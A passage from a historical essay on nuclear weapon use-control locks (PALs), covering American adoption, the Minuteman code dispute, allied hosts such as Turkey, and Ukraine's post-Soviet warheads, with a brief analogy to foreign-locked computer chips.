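In March 1963 the government gave the locks the highest national priority, in the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The programme still took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. Some weapons had locks by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not, although even the cheapest of Wiesner's programmes included them. During the crisis the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. Engineers found the locks too heavy for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry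 to fire.

In 1974, when Greece and Turkey clashed over Cyprus, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs. Installing the rest took until 1976, about twelve years longer than Wiesner had estimated for the broadest programme. Many of the locks in place by then were mechanical, a type that Wiesner had proposed only as a stopgap and that was still common in 1981.

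Kennedy's order applied to NATO commands and did not cover strategic weapons, the long-range bombers and missiles meant for a war with the Soviet Union. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, its main land-based missile, until it had a feasibility report, according to the Defense Department's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). By the early 1970s officials were taking the danger from insiders more seriously, and bombers and strategic missiles got coded control systems by 1976 or 1977.

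The Navy was the last service to accept the locks. Its officers could argue that no foreigners had custody of weapons at sea, that an enemy was unlikely to capture them there, and that a submarine might not be able to receive a code. Instead of a code, a submarine crew needed several keys and the cooperation of many of its members to launch. Some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had PALs, but the Navy activated them only when it brought the weapons ashore. In 1997, 35 years after Kennedy's order, the Navy was still planning to add coded controls to its missile submarines. It later added them, so the communications problem, though real, evidently had a solution.

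The United States first worked on locking the weapons that foreigners might seize, and it left submarines, which only Americans could reach, without coded locks the longest. This sequence fits what Holifield and Lemnitzer wanted better than it fits Kennedy's broad order, although the 1974 discovery shows that locks were delayed even on the weapons that everyone agreed should have them.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

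The best-known claim about military resistance comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who became a critic of American nuclear policy. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) claimed that SAC had installed the locks but quietly set them all to zeros, because it worried more about delays in wartime than about unauthorised launches. These locks were coded controls in the launch system, not PALs inside the warheads, but they had a similar purpose. According to Blair, crews had to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, had told Blair that he personally saw to the installation of the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

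After the story of the all-zero code spread in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force for an explanation. The Air Force replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a blog, the Air Force also explained that a crew must first unlock the missile and then command it to launch from two separate control centres, with codes that the centres don't store.

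Blair (2015) answered by quoting the June 1973 version of a Minuteman technical manual, which put the normal setting of the eight code switches at 00000000. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on the same panel, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a code first. In the 1978 version, the checklist included this step, and the panel was new. Blair said that the Air Force had shown Congress a picture of the later panel and implied that the procedure had been the same throughout the 1970s.

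He also quoted SAC's own history for 1977 on a programme called Rivet Save. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would work longer hours. To make those hours bearable, it planned to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. That weakened the two-person rule, so SAC needed a technical safeguard to replace it. According to the history, SAC had to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the code that enabled the missiles. From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order.

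Blair and the Air Force could both be partly right. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the panel that sent the unlocking command. The equipment may have stored a secret code, and the zeros may only have been where the crew left the dials. If so, the Air Force could truthfully say that eight zeros had never unlocked a missile. This is a guess, and Blair, who had sat at the panel, insisted that the zeros were the code.

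But it makes little difference to control, because in either case a crew before 1977 could unlock its missiles without receiving anything from outside. The passage from SAC's history is the best evidence for this, because SAC's historian wrote it decades before the dispute and had no obvious reason to invent a weakness. The public parts of the Air Force's reply don't contradict it. The main reason for caution is that the quotations come through Blair, who was a party to the dispute.

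The two-person rule still kept any one officer from launching alone. What was missing was a lock against officers who agreed to launch together.

If Blair was right, SAC had defeated the purpose of a safeguard that the Secretary of Defense believed he had put in place, though it hadn't disobeyed Kennedy's written order, because Minuteman wasn't under a NATO command. Like the commanders in Europe, SAC accepted a working lock when the lock brought a benefit it wanted, in this case smaller crews.

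### Did the state want the locks?

Feaver's later work treats civilian control as a relationship between principals (elected leaders and the officials they appoint) and agents (the armed services). An agent usually knows more about the job than the principal who assigned it and may have different priorities, so the principal needs some way of checking the agent's work. A coded lock looks ideal to the principal, because he doesn't have to trust or watch a missile crew that physically can't launch without his code.

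A lock reduces the need to check on the crew, but somebody still has to check on whoever runs the lock, because the principal doesn't install it himself. The President could order locks and Congress could pay for them, but military organisations put them into service and managed the codes. McNamara had no easy way to find out what the dials in a missile bunker were set to. Blair (2014), in a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, wrote that presidents and defence secretaries were often unaware of the dangers in their own arsenal.

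Support for the locks within the U.S. government depended on which weapons they were for. Congress, the White House and, with some reluctance, the Joint Chiefs all saw a use for locks on weapons that allies might seize. For weapons in American hands, the White House imposed locks on services that didn't want them, and against the wishes of the committee that had first proposed them. The services later accepted locks in exchange for dispersal or savings. The locks didn't bind the President, so nobody in the dispute was proposing a lock on their own power.

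The American record still supports the idea that a lock works only if the code-holder wants it, provided that "code-holder" means the people who manage the codes. The President wanted the locks, but that wasn't enough to give Minuteman a working one. SAC, the subordinate that the lock was supposed to restrain, controlled for years whether it restrained anyone. An allied squadron in Germany or Turkey had no such control, because the Americans kept the codes.

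## Did the locks restrain allied governments that hosted American weapons?

American weapons in allied countries may show that a lock can bind another state. That would challenge the explanation that the locks worked because a state was locking its own weapons against its own people. Turkey, Greece and West Germany were sovereign states, and their officers didn't answer to the Pentagon. Congress had allies in mind when it first asked for locks. American weapons have been on allied soil for decades, and no host has taken one.

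There is no public record of a host trying to defeat an American lock. The hosts may have held back because of the locks, because of the American guards or because they depended on the United States. They may also never have wanted to take a bomb. Three crises, all involving Turkey, help to separate these explanations. In each, American officials or outside specialists worried about who might end up with the weapons. The weapons had no PALs in 1962, while those in Turkey in 2016 probably had the best available.

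### Who had custody of a bomb on a German aircraft?

Custody was fairly simple while American units stored the weapons meant for allied forces in bunkers called igloos. Only Americans guarded the igloos, and the weapons were to stay inside until war broke out.

Newer weapons had to be ready much faster. Phillip Farley, a State Department official, explained to a superior that spreading the weapons out and using them quickly required American forces to attach some to foreign aircraft on alert and join others to missiles at the launch sites, according to a summary in National Security Archive notes reprinted by OpEdNews. That put foreign personnel close to live weapons in peacetime. A 1960 American proposal to supply Genie, a nuclear rocket, for British interceptors would have gone further, because British pilots would have taken off with it when war merely seemed close. The Joint Committee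 on Atomic Energy objected so strongly that the administration shelved the idea.

The agreements with host governments didn't settle who really controlled a bomb in this position. In February 1961 John Pender, a lawyer at the State Department, quoted a typical clause, which made custody "the responsibility of the United States" and provided for American personnel to carry it out, but didn't specify how. The department had tried to send an official to look at the sites the previous summer, but General Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, objected, and the official got only as far as Paris. The department had already assured the Soviet Union that the United States kept exclusive custody of these weapons, though none of its diplomats had inspected the arrangement.

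Members of Congress visited more than fifteen of the bases, in eight countries. In the letter accompanying its findings, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned President Kennedy about unauthorised use under a "fictional" custody system.

It was doubtful whether such nominal American custody was legal. General Maxwell Taylor explained in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* that the Atomic Energy Act did not settle the question. But the executive branch had accepted Congress's view that a President couldn't transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses. A bomb on a German fighter was arguably still American because an American stood next to it, but if he couldn't have stopped the pilot, it's hard to see in what sense he had custody of it. Kennedy himself wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed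 to law", according to the National Security Archive. The notes in OpEdNews show that the committee also questioned whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied fighter-bombers.

Custody rules also applied to some Americans. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978) reports that state National Guards manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States in 1969. The guardsmen were not Defense Department employees, so they couldn't have custody of the warheads on their Nike Hercules missiles. A separate detachment stayed at each site and controlled access to a plug that armed the warhead. Withholding the plug worked much like a lock, as long as the detachment was there.

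### Control without custody

Pender returned to the problem in July 1961, when he reviewed, for the State Department's legal adviser, a Pentagon proposal for locks. Marvin Stern, the Pentagon official behind the proposal, had suggested that a lock would help meet the legal requirement for American custody. Pender doubted this because a lock would give the United States control over the weapon's use, but an ally could still seize the weapon. The lock therefore might not settle the dispute over custody, though Pender added that it "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure".

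A lock might restrain an allied host by making an American bomb less worth seizing. A commander who seized one would have to overpower American soldiers and would wreck his country's relations with the United States. He might do that to get a working nuclear weapon in the middle of a war, but he'd be less likely to do it for a bomb he couldn't set off. Even a breakable lock has this effect if breaking it would take longer than the commander thinks he has.

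But a lock does little to stop a government from seizing a bomb for reasons other than using it. The government might want to bargain with the bomb, or to study its design and extract the nuclear material. It might also want to stop the Americans from taking the bomb away, or from using it and drawing the country into a war.

Pender also noticed a gap in the military's plans. The Joint Chiefs had written that the American custodians knew how to destroy weapons about to fall into enemy hands and had the means to do it, but they made no similar statement about weapons that allies might seize. Pender observed that American custody arrangements weren't always designed to deal with seizure by friendly forces. He thought that even a simple mechanical lock, which was available immediately or almost immediately, would minimise or eliminate the danger of allied forces using a weapon they had seized.

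Besides locks, the congressional committee's 1961 report proposed at least two American guards for every weapon in transit, American vehicles always ready to evacuate warheads in an emergency, and American equipment on hand to destroy the warheads if evacuation failed. So the people who first pressed for locks evidently didn't expect a lock alone to restrain a host government.

### The Jupiters in October 1962

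In October 1959 Turkey agreed to accept 15 Jupiter missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union. Turkey controlled the missiles and the United States controlled the warheads. In its report, the committee had opposed building the Turkish sites because it thought they were vulnerable and the country was unstable. The missiles were installed anyway, and they still had no PALs when the Cuban missile crisis began.

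On 20 October 1962 Kennedy told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, to have the Joint Chiefs send new orders to the Americans at the Jupiter bases in Turkey not to fire without his direct authorisation, even if the Soviet Union attacked them. History News Network's *October 22* recounts that Kennedy asked Nitze two days later, a few hours before announcing the blockade of Cuba, whether he had done it. Nitze replied that the Chiefs saw no need because such orders were already out. He added that the Chiefs believed a Soviet nuclear attack would require executing the European Defense Plan immediately, and when Kennedy asked what the plan was, Nitze told him it was nuclear war.

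Kennedy worried that if American forces attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might hit the bases in Turkey as a limited reprisal, and the men there might conclude that a general war had begun. He said he didn't think "we ought to accept the Chiefs' word on that one".

A Pentagon review the year before supported the Chiefs' point about existing orders. According to the notes in OpEdNews, it found that units with nuclear weapons already had instructions not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. Kennedy wanted that authority to come from him, and he wanted the men at the launch sites to know this.

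Within an hour Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent NATO's commander a message that nobody was to fire the Jupiters in Turkey or Italy without the President's specific authorisation. If anyone tried to fire them after an attack, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons". Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, described the order to the Chiefs that afternoon. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 22*, he said the President wanted the warheads destroyed if "our angry allies" were in danger of taking them. The notes were handwritten in 1976, so McNamara's exact words are uncertain, but his version concerns the theft of a warhead, while Taylor's message concerns a launch from the base.

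The warheads in Turkey had no locks, so locks played no part in restraining Turkey here. American control depended on custodians who would wreck their own warheads if they had to, possibly while surrounded by armed Turkish soldiers. Kennedy was trying to make sure these custodians would obey him, but he was relying on a message to them to do it. A PAL would have stopped both the Turks and the Americans from using the warheads without his authorization, as long as he had kept the code away from the base.

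The Soviet Union didn't attack the bases, and nobody is known to have tried to launch a missile or take a warhead. This makes the later cases harder to interpret, because if Turkey left American warheads alone when they had no locks, the locks may not be why it did so after they were installed.

The United States did get the weapons back. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Wilson Center, 2023) describes how the US Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in April 1963 under a secret deal with the Soviet Union. The Turkish military was reluctant and needed special incentives to cooperate. So even a friendly host that had not tried to take the warheads had some bargaining power over their removal.

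### Greece and Turkey in 1974

In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, were close to war with each other. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger found out that many tactical weapons had no PALs. According to the memoirs of Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, Schlesinger also learned that some commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons.

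Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a host with a motive, since a country at war with its neighbour has an obvious use for a nuclear bomb. But the evidence rests on Reed's recollection and concerns some commanders, not their governments. Later accounts of the crisis report that American forces took the bombs off Greek and Turkish alert aircraft and put them into storage. This probably mattered more than the locks, because a commander needed a disobedient pilot and a hesitant sentry to get a bomb from an alert aircraft, but would have had to attack American troops to get one from a guarded bunker.

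The Cyprus crisis gives only mixed support to the view, often offered, that allies behaved because they depended on Washington. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, recounts that the Ford administration enraged both Greece and Turkey. It chose not to push Turkey to withdraw from Cyprus, and Greece pulled its forces out of NATO's military structure. Congress then suspended military aid to Turkey, and Turkey shut down important American intelligence facilities. Both governments were evidently willing to damage the alliance when angry enough.

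Neither Greece nor Turkey is known to have interfered with the American nuclear weapons on its territory. One explanation is that closing a listening post and seizing a bomb are very different acts. A government that closes a foreign facility is exercising its rights over its own territory, and it can reopen the facility later as part of a bargain. Seizing a bomb would have meant fighting American soldiers for American property, and both governments had many other ways to defy Washington.

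American officials still worried about the weapons in Turkey. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had been concerned about the country's stability for years. Norstad denied a claim that he had twice almost ordered the evacuation of all the weapons there. The concern returned in mid-1975, when Turkey was closing American bases. At a White House meeting with President Ford and Schlesinger, General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Turks had been behaving "responsibly". Brown was judging Turkey's intentions, which the government would have had less need to do if it had been sure that the locks and guards would hold.

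The locks may have protected some of the weapons in 1974, but they can't explain why the unlocked ones stayed where they were. American officials finished installing locks over the next two years, which shows they thought locks were worth having against a host government.

### Incirlik in July 2016

By 2016 the US Air Force could store the bombs in Europe in vaults built into the concrete floors of aircraft shelters. It had installed 215 vaults at 13 sites in seven countries, starting in the late 1980s. Each vault holds up to four bombs below the floor under a hardened lid, and cameras, motion detectors and other sensors monitor the shelter. A crew can raise the bombs and load them in minutes, so live bombs no longer have to sit in distant bunkers or hang from aircraft for weeks with a sentry beside them.

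Incirlik, a Turkish air base that American forces share, had some of these vaults. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that the vaults there held about 50 B61 bombs. According to published lists, the types of B61 kept in Europe have category F locks, the most advanced kind.

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the plotters' fighters. The coup collapsed within a day. The government closed the airspace around the base, cut off its mains power for about a week, and arrested the Turkish general who commanded it. The Americans ran their part of the base on generators. No public evidence suggests that either the plotters or the government approached the vaults.

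Specialists disagreed about how long the bombs would have been safe. Eric Schlosser, a historian of nuclear accidents, gave the most alarming estimate in *The H-Bombs in Turkey*, a *New Yorker* article published that month. He thought someone with the right tools and training could open a vault, take out a bomb and bypass its PAL in a few hours. In August the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, said it was impossible to know whether the United States could have kept control of the bombs through a long civil conflict in Turkey.

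Schlosser's estimate of a few hours is hard to reconcile with the belief Stein and Feaver reported in 1987 that even a national laboratory couldn't set off a weapon with one of the best locks without the code. Schlosser had researched American nuclear weapons for years, but he didn't explain his estimate in the article. A thief who triggered the tamper response would be left with a broken bomb. Stein and Feaver seem more likely to be right on the technical point, though nobody outside the government can check.

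Even if they are, a government that kept 50 disabled bombs could still try to build new weapons from their material without the code. Schlosser also pointed out that an attacker could put explosives on top of a vault and spread radioactive material in seconds, which a PAL would not prevent.

The power cut and the closed airspace point to a weakness in the American plans for removing the bombs. The United States had no fighter wing permanently based at Incirlik, so it would have had to fly in transport aircraft to take the bombs away. Turkey had just shown that it could stop flights, and it could use the bombs as leverage whether or not they had locks. In October 2019, after Turkish forces attacked American-backed Kurdish fighters in Syria, the *New York Times* reported that American officials were reviewing plans to evacuate the bombs. One official told the paper that the bombs had in effect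 become Erdoğan's hostages.

So the lock probably made little difference during the 2016 coup. The coup was short, and neither side had an obvious use for a nuclear bomb. Anyone who wanted one would first have had to get past the American guards and the vaults. The lock would have mattered a great deal if a faction had got hold of a bomb, but none did.

### Binding a state or buying time

None of these cases shows a lock binding a state, but they are consistent with a lock giving a nearby owner time to recover or destroy the weapon. The lock is enough only if breaking it takes longer than the owner needs to act. An American custodian standing beside a Jupiter warhead could have acted in minutes, but removing bombs from Incirlik might have taken days, even with Turkish permission.

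How long a lock must hold therefore depends on whether the thief is a mutinous unit or the host government. If a Turkish colonel had seized a bomb in 1974, the government in Ankara would probably have helped the Americans recover it, or at least let them through, so a lock that held for a day or two might have been enough. If the government itself had ordered the seizure, it could have blocked the roads and runways and kept the Americans out for months, and the lock would have had to hold that long. Locks were well suited to stopping the "Colonel's Revolt" that Holifield feared, but much less suited to stopping a determined government, the one danger that Wiesner told Kennedy the early equipment couldn't fully meet.

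The hosts also gave up very little. The locks kept them from acquiring a power they had never had. The warheads belonged to the United States, so accepting the locks didn't mean letting a foreign power lock up their own arsenals. Some hosts wanted more of a say. The Italian government, for example, wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the National Security Archive. A host could negotiate for that, as others did with dual-key vetoes, refuse to take the weapons, or ask for their removal later.

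The objection does correct the argument in one respect. A lock can restrain people who aren't the code-holder's subordinates, including foreign soldiers under a foreign government, provided that the owner stays close to the weapon. It's also reasonable to think that the locks deterred some allied officers, as Pender expected, because a bomb that won't go off is hardly worth a fight with the United States. But deterrence is hard to observe from outside, and both governments would have had reasons to hide a failed attempt. The public record contains no case in which a host sent the American guards away, kept the bombs and had its engineers try to bypass the locks.

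## What did Ukraine's possession of warheads without their codes show?

Ukraine came closer to that than any NATO host. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, thousands of its nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, and the power to order a launch passed to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. Ukraine had missile factories, experienced engineers and a bitter quarrel with the government that held the codes. Its own soldiers were soon guarding the warheads. The last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996.

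A government with a data centre full of foreign-locked chips would be in a position similar to Ukraine's. It would have the hardware and plenty of time, but the keys would be in another country. There is no public evidence that Ukraine ever broke the codes, but there is little evidence that it seriously tried, so the case is a weaker test of the lock than it first appears.

### What did Ukraine inherit?

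Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, a study of Ukraine's nuclear debate based on archives and interviews, give these figures for the arsenal:

| Weapons in Ukraine in 1991 | Nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 130 SS-19 missiles, six warheads each | 780 |
| 46 SS-24 missiles, ten warheads each | 460 |
| Cruise missiles for 44 long-range bombers | 1,068 |
| Tactical (short-range) weapons | 2,883 |

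Estimates of the number of cruise missiles vary, with some as low as 500. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by an American diplomat who took part in the later negotiations, puts the number of strategic warheads (those on long-range missiles and bombers) at about 1,900. That was considerably more than Britain, France and China had between them.

Ukraine gave up its tactical weapons first. It had agreed to send them all to Russia by July 1992, but in February President Leonid Kravchuk stopped the shipments, and in March he complained that Ukraine had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling the weapons. Shipments resumed after an agreement in April. On a visit to Washington in early May, Kravchuk said that about half the weapons had left. The next day he said they had all left, apart from those of the Black Sea Fleet, which both countries claimed. Pifer suggests that either Kravchuk's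 defence ministry had failed to tell him or Russia had removed the weapons without telling Ukrainian officials.

Moscow may have hurried to remove the tactical weapons from Ukraine because it didn't trust their locks. In *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), Mariana Budjeryn assumed that all Soviet tactical weapons had PALs. Polina Sinovets questioned this in a review of the book, *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). General Evgenii Maslin, who ran the Russian directorate in charge of nuclear weapons, had written that Russia's forces weren't fully equipped with PALs until 1993. Sinovets inferred that the tactical weapons in Ukraine probably had none, or that Russian officers couldn't be sure they did. When Kravchuk halted the shipments, Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons might be destroyed where they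 stood.

If she is right, Russia relied least on its locks where they were weakest, and took those weapons back instead. But tactical weapons were also much easier to move. Russia couldn't have removed 176 missiles from their silos quickly, even if it had distrusted their locks.

### Who could launch the missiles, and who guarded them?

Under agreements of December 1991, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan shared the decision to launch and would consult over a special telephone line before anyone used a strategic weapon. Nothing technical enforced the consultation. Yeltsin had the "nuclear briefcase", which he could activate with a physical key and a six-digit code, while Kravchuk had only the telephone. According to Kazakhstan's president, Yeltsin had also issued a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency.

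Kravchuk worried about a launch from Ukraine that he hadn't approved. He pointed out that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation for a decision made somewhere else. He wanted a "blocking button" to stop a launch, and in April 1992 he put the idea to a meeting of ministers and weapons experts, according to Sinovets and Budjeryn. Yakiv Aizenberg, who ran Khartron, a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems, said that engineers couldn't build a button into the command system unless Russia agreed. A week later the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, still ordered the development of technical means to prevent a launch.

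Kravchuk and General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, agreed on a spoken password, and Mikhtyuk was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it. Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that no missile could leave Ukraine unless both presidents ordered it. Budjeryn's book calls this only a "procedural veto". When Pifer raised the difference in 2025, Budjeryn replied that both descriptions fit the same arrangement, since giving the password amounted to giving the order. The arrangement looked like a dual key from outside, but it depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's willingness to disobey Moscow, and no crisis ever tested it.

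The lock kept Ukraine from launching the missiles but gave Ukraine no way to stop Russia from launching them. For Kravchuk, the inability to stop a launch was the more urgent problem, because he feared an accident or a Russian decision to launch and showed much less interest in a Ukrainian strike.

Ukraine had more success in gaining custody of the warheads. In April 1992 Kravchuk claimed "administrative control" of the strategic forces, which covered everything about the units except the launch system. Budjeryn's book said that Moscow had kept the central warhead stores. Pifer recalled that Ukrainian officials told the Americans otherwise in 1993, and retired Russian officers later confirmed to him that only Ukrainian personnel had guarded the warheads. The officers said they had trusted the guards because they had served together in the Soviet missile forces. Budjeryn accepted the correction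 in her reply to Pifer and colleagues. She had since read the memoir of a former missile division commander, who wrote that the stores joined Ukraine's armed forces in 1992.

It is less clear whom these officers would have obeyed. Ukrainian officials said that all military personnel outside the Black Sea Fleet had sworn loyalty to Ukraine in 1992. But Budjeryn's book dates the senior missile commanders' oath to February 1994, and Pifer wrote that he didn't know what to make of the two accounts. If the later date is right, the commanders swore loyalty only after Ukraine had agreed to give up the warheads. Before then, an order from Kyiv to seize control of the missiles might have split the units that had to carry it out.

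There is also some doubt about where all the codes were. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes an official American history that places the "preplanned launch codes" in the missile army's underground command centres, which were presumably in Ukraine. It is unclear from the quotation whether the codes were any use without a signal from Moscow. According to the same history, nobody denied Moscow's authority to launch.

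### Did Kyiv want to be able to use them?

Ukraine had declared in July 1990, while it was still part of the Soviet Union, that it would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl disaster four years earlier had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and politicians doubted that the country could be independent with Moscow's missiles on its territory.

The quarrel with Russia complicated this. In early 1992 Russian politicians challenged Ukraine's right to Crimea, and Yeltsin claimed the whole Black Sea Fleet. By December Ukraine's foreign ministry claimed a right to own the weapons. In July 1993 the Rada voted 226 to 15 for a doctrine that endorsed this claim but said Ukraine wouldn't use them. *Proliferation and Nonproliferation in Ukraine*, a US Army study, describes a strong shift that year in public and elite opinion towards keeping the weapons.

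Ukrainians meant different things by "ownership." To Kravchuk, it meant that Ukraine could demand security guarantees and payment for the uranium in the warheads. Yuriy Kostenko, the environment minister, wanted to keep the 46 SS-24s until they wore out, to give Ukraine time to find other protection. He thought that even missiles Ukraine couldn't fire would make it safer than having none. General Volodymyr Tolubko, a former missile division commander, spoke openly of deterrence, but he wanted Ukraine to run the force jointly with Russia, apparently to deter the United States.

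Some people in the Russian military liked that idea. The chief of Ukraine's general staff, Anatoliy Lopata, recalled that as late as 1994 a Russian deputy defence minister offered to leave the missiles in Ukraine. Russia would keep operational control, and Ukraine would have administrative control and the power to block a launch. This was close to what Kravchuk had asked for two years earlier. Ukraine's foreign ministry refused the offer because it would have tied the country to a military alliance with Russia.

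Few officials, if any, seem to have pushed for independent launch control. Kravchuk and Kostenko told Budjeryn in 2017 that the government had never seriously considered it, and Lopata said nobody had asked the general staff to work on it. But these are recollections from people with a reason to look responsible. Sinovets, citing her own interview with Kravchuk a year earlier, writes that he was apparently interested in exploring a Ukrainian deterrent.

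### How long would Ukraine have needed?

Most published estimates are between six and eighteen months. Sinovets and Budjeryn take that range from two American analysts writing in 1993, Martin DeWing and William Kincade, but don't explain the reasoning behind it. Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers thought Ukraine would need six months to a year to decipher the codes, and that they said it was already making every effort to do so.

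The Russian officers had a reason to exaggerate, since an alarming estimate would encourage Washington to press Ukraine harder. Sinovets and Budjeryn mention 1993 reports from the Russian military and the CIA that Ukrainians had tampered with the command system. They conclude that such reports are hard to confirm or to tell apart from Russian scaremongering.

Ukraine's industry is the best reason to take the estimates seriously. Khartron had built guidance systems for another Soviet missile, the SS-18. Monolit, a firm in Kharkiv, had made command and control hardware for Soviet missiles, including devices that blocked unauthorised access. Ukrainian engineers wouldn't necessarily have had to work out any codes, because they could have replaced the parts that required them.

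Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer who told the story of the all-zero codes, made the most detailed assessment. His work on Soviet safeguards drew partly on extensive interviews with former officers of the Soviet missile forces, according to the author note in Blair (1992). By Sinovets and Budjeryn's account of his conclusions, the answer depended greatly on the weapon.

The bombers' cruise missiles had the weakest protection. The Soviets normally kept the warheads in stores about a mile from the runways, so their security depended mainly on the guards. The missiles had PALs, but Blair called these "just gimmicks designed to buy time". The Russian officers quoted in *Time* also worried most about the cruise missiles and bombs.

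Blair thought the SS-24 would be the easiest of the silo missiles to take over, because a Ukrainian factory had produced it. Ukraine would still have had to build its own guidance system and blocking devices for it. *Ukraine: Independent Nuclear Weapons Capability Rising*, a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, also picked the SS-24s as the likely basis of a Ukrainian force. But the SS-24 was designed to reach the United States, and its minimum range was about 2,700 kilometres, so it couldn't hit anything in European Russia.

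Tests had shown that the SS-19 worked at about 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to Moscow from one of the Ukrainian bases. But none of the people who argued for keeping missiles asked to keep the SS-19s. Russia had built and maintained them, they ran on a toxic and corrosive fuel, and their service life would end in 1998.

All of these estimates are forecasts, and no public account describes a Ukrainian team opening a warhead or a launch panel to check them. Still, the codes alone could explain the outcome only if the estimates were badly wrong, because Ukraine had the warheads for about 54 months, three times the longest estimate. The estimates also concern Soviet equipment, and if Stein and Feaver were right about the best American PALs, a similar attempt on those might have failed however long it went on.

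### The problems a code wouldn't have solved

Soon after independence, senior officers of the missile army spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials discussing what an independent force would require. The first question in Pifer's account of the meeting is whether Ukraine could develop a system to control and launch the missiles. Ukraine would still have faced most of the other questions even if Yeltsin had handed over his nuclear briefcase.

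The warheads needed delicate maintenance and would last 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire before 2000. They also contained tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, which decays over time, so Ukraine would have had to find a supply. It had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it couldn't be confident that an ageing or rebuilt warhead would work. It would also have needed satellite data to target the missiles and an early warning system for the force.

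Replacing the warheads would have been harder still. Robin Möser, another of the book's reviewers, wrote in 2025 that Ukraine's inheritance allowed it in principle to enrich uranium and produce plutonium. Budjeryn corrected him, pointing out that Ukraine could mine and mill uranium but lacked the facilities for the other essential stages of the process. It knew how to build those facilities but didn't have the money.

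Estimates of the cost vary, partly because they cover different things. In mid-1993 Ukraine's space agency considered building a control and guidance system for the SS-24s, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory. A former director told Budjeryn that the agency thought all three were possible for about $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected reprocessing material from expired warheads to cost another $400 million to $500 million a year. In Pifer's account of the officers' meeting, the total was certainly in the billions and perhaps in the tens of billions. Ukraine's economy was shrinking fast at the time.

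Sinovets and Budjeryn don't think any of this made a Ukrainian bomb impossible. Ukraine had uranium mines, research reactors, nearly 300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and, according to unconfirmed reports, a warhead design. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs from a worse start. The comparison is fair on technology, but those countries badly wanted the bomb, and none of them had to build it while depending on a hostile neighbour for reactor fuel. Russia supplied the fuel for Ukraine's nuclear plants, which provided about 30 per cent of the country's energy.

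### Why did Ukraine give them up?

In January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine would send its strategic warheads to Russia. In return it would get reactor fuel to match the uranium in the warheads, American money for dismantling the missiles and bombers, and security assurances. In December Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons, and received the assurances in the Budapest Memorandum. Russia broke those assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again with its full invasion in 2022. Since then people have argued about what Ukraine gave up.

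The Cato Institute argues that Ukraine gave up very little by surrendering the warheads, because it couldn't launch the missiles or use the warheads, and so couldn't deter anyone with them. This was true in 1992, but it leaves open whether Ukraine could have made the weapons usable by 1994. The United States and Russia also behaved as though the weapons mattered. James Baker, the American Secretary of State, made their removal a personal priority, and officials spent two years bargaining over them. If lacking the codes had made the warheads permanently useless to Ukraine, the United States would still have worried about theft and accidents, but it would have had much less reason to fear Ukraine becoming a nuclear state.

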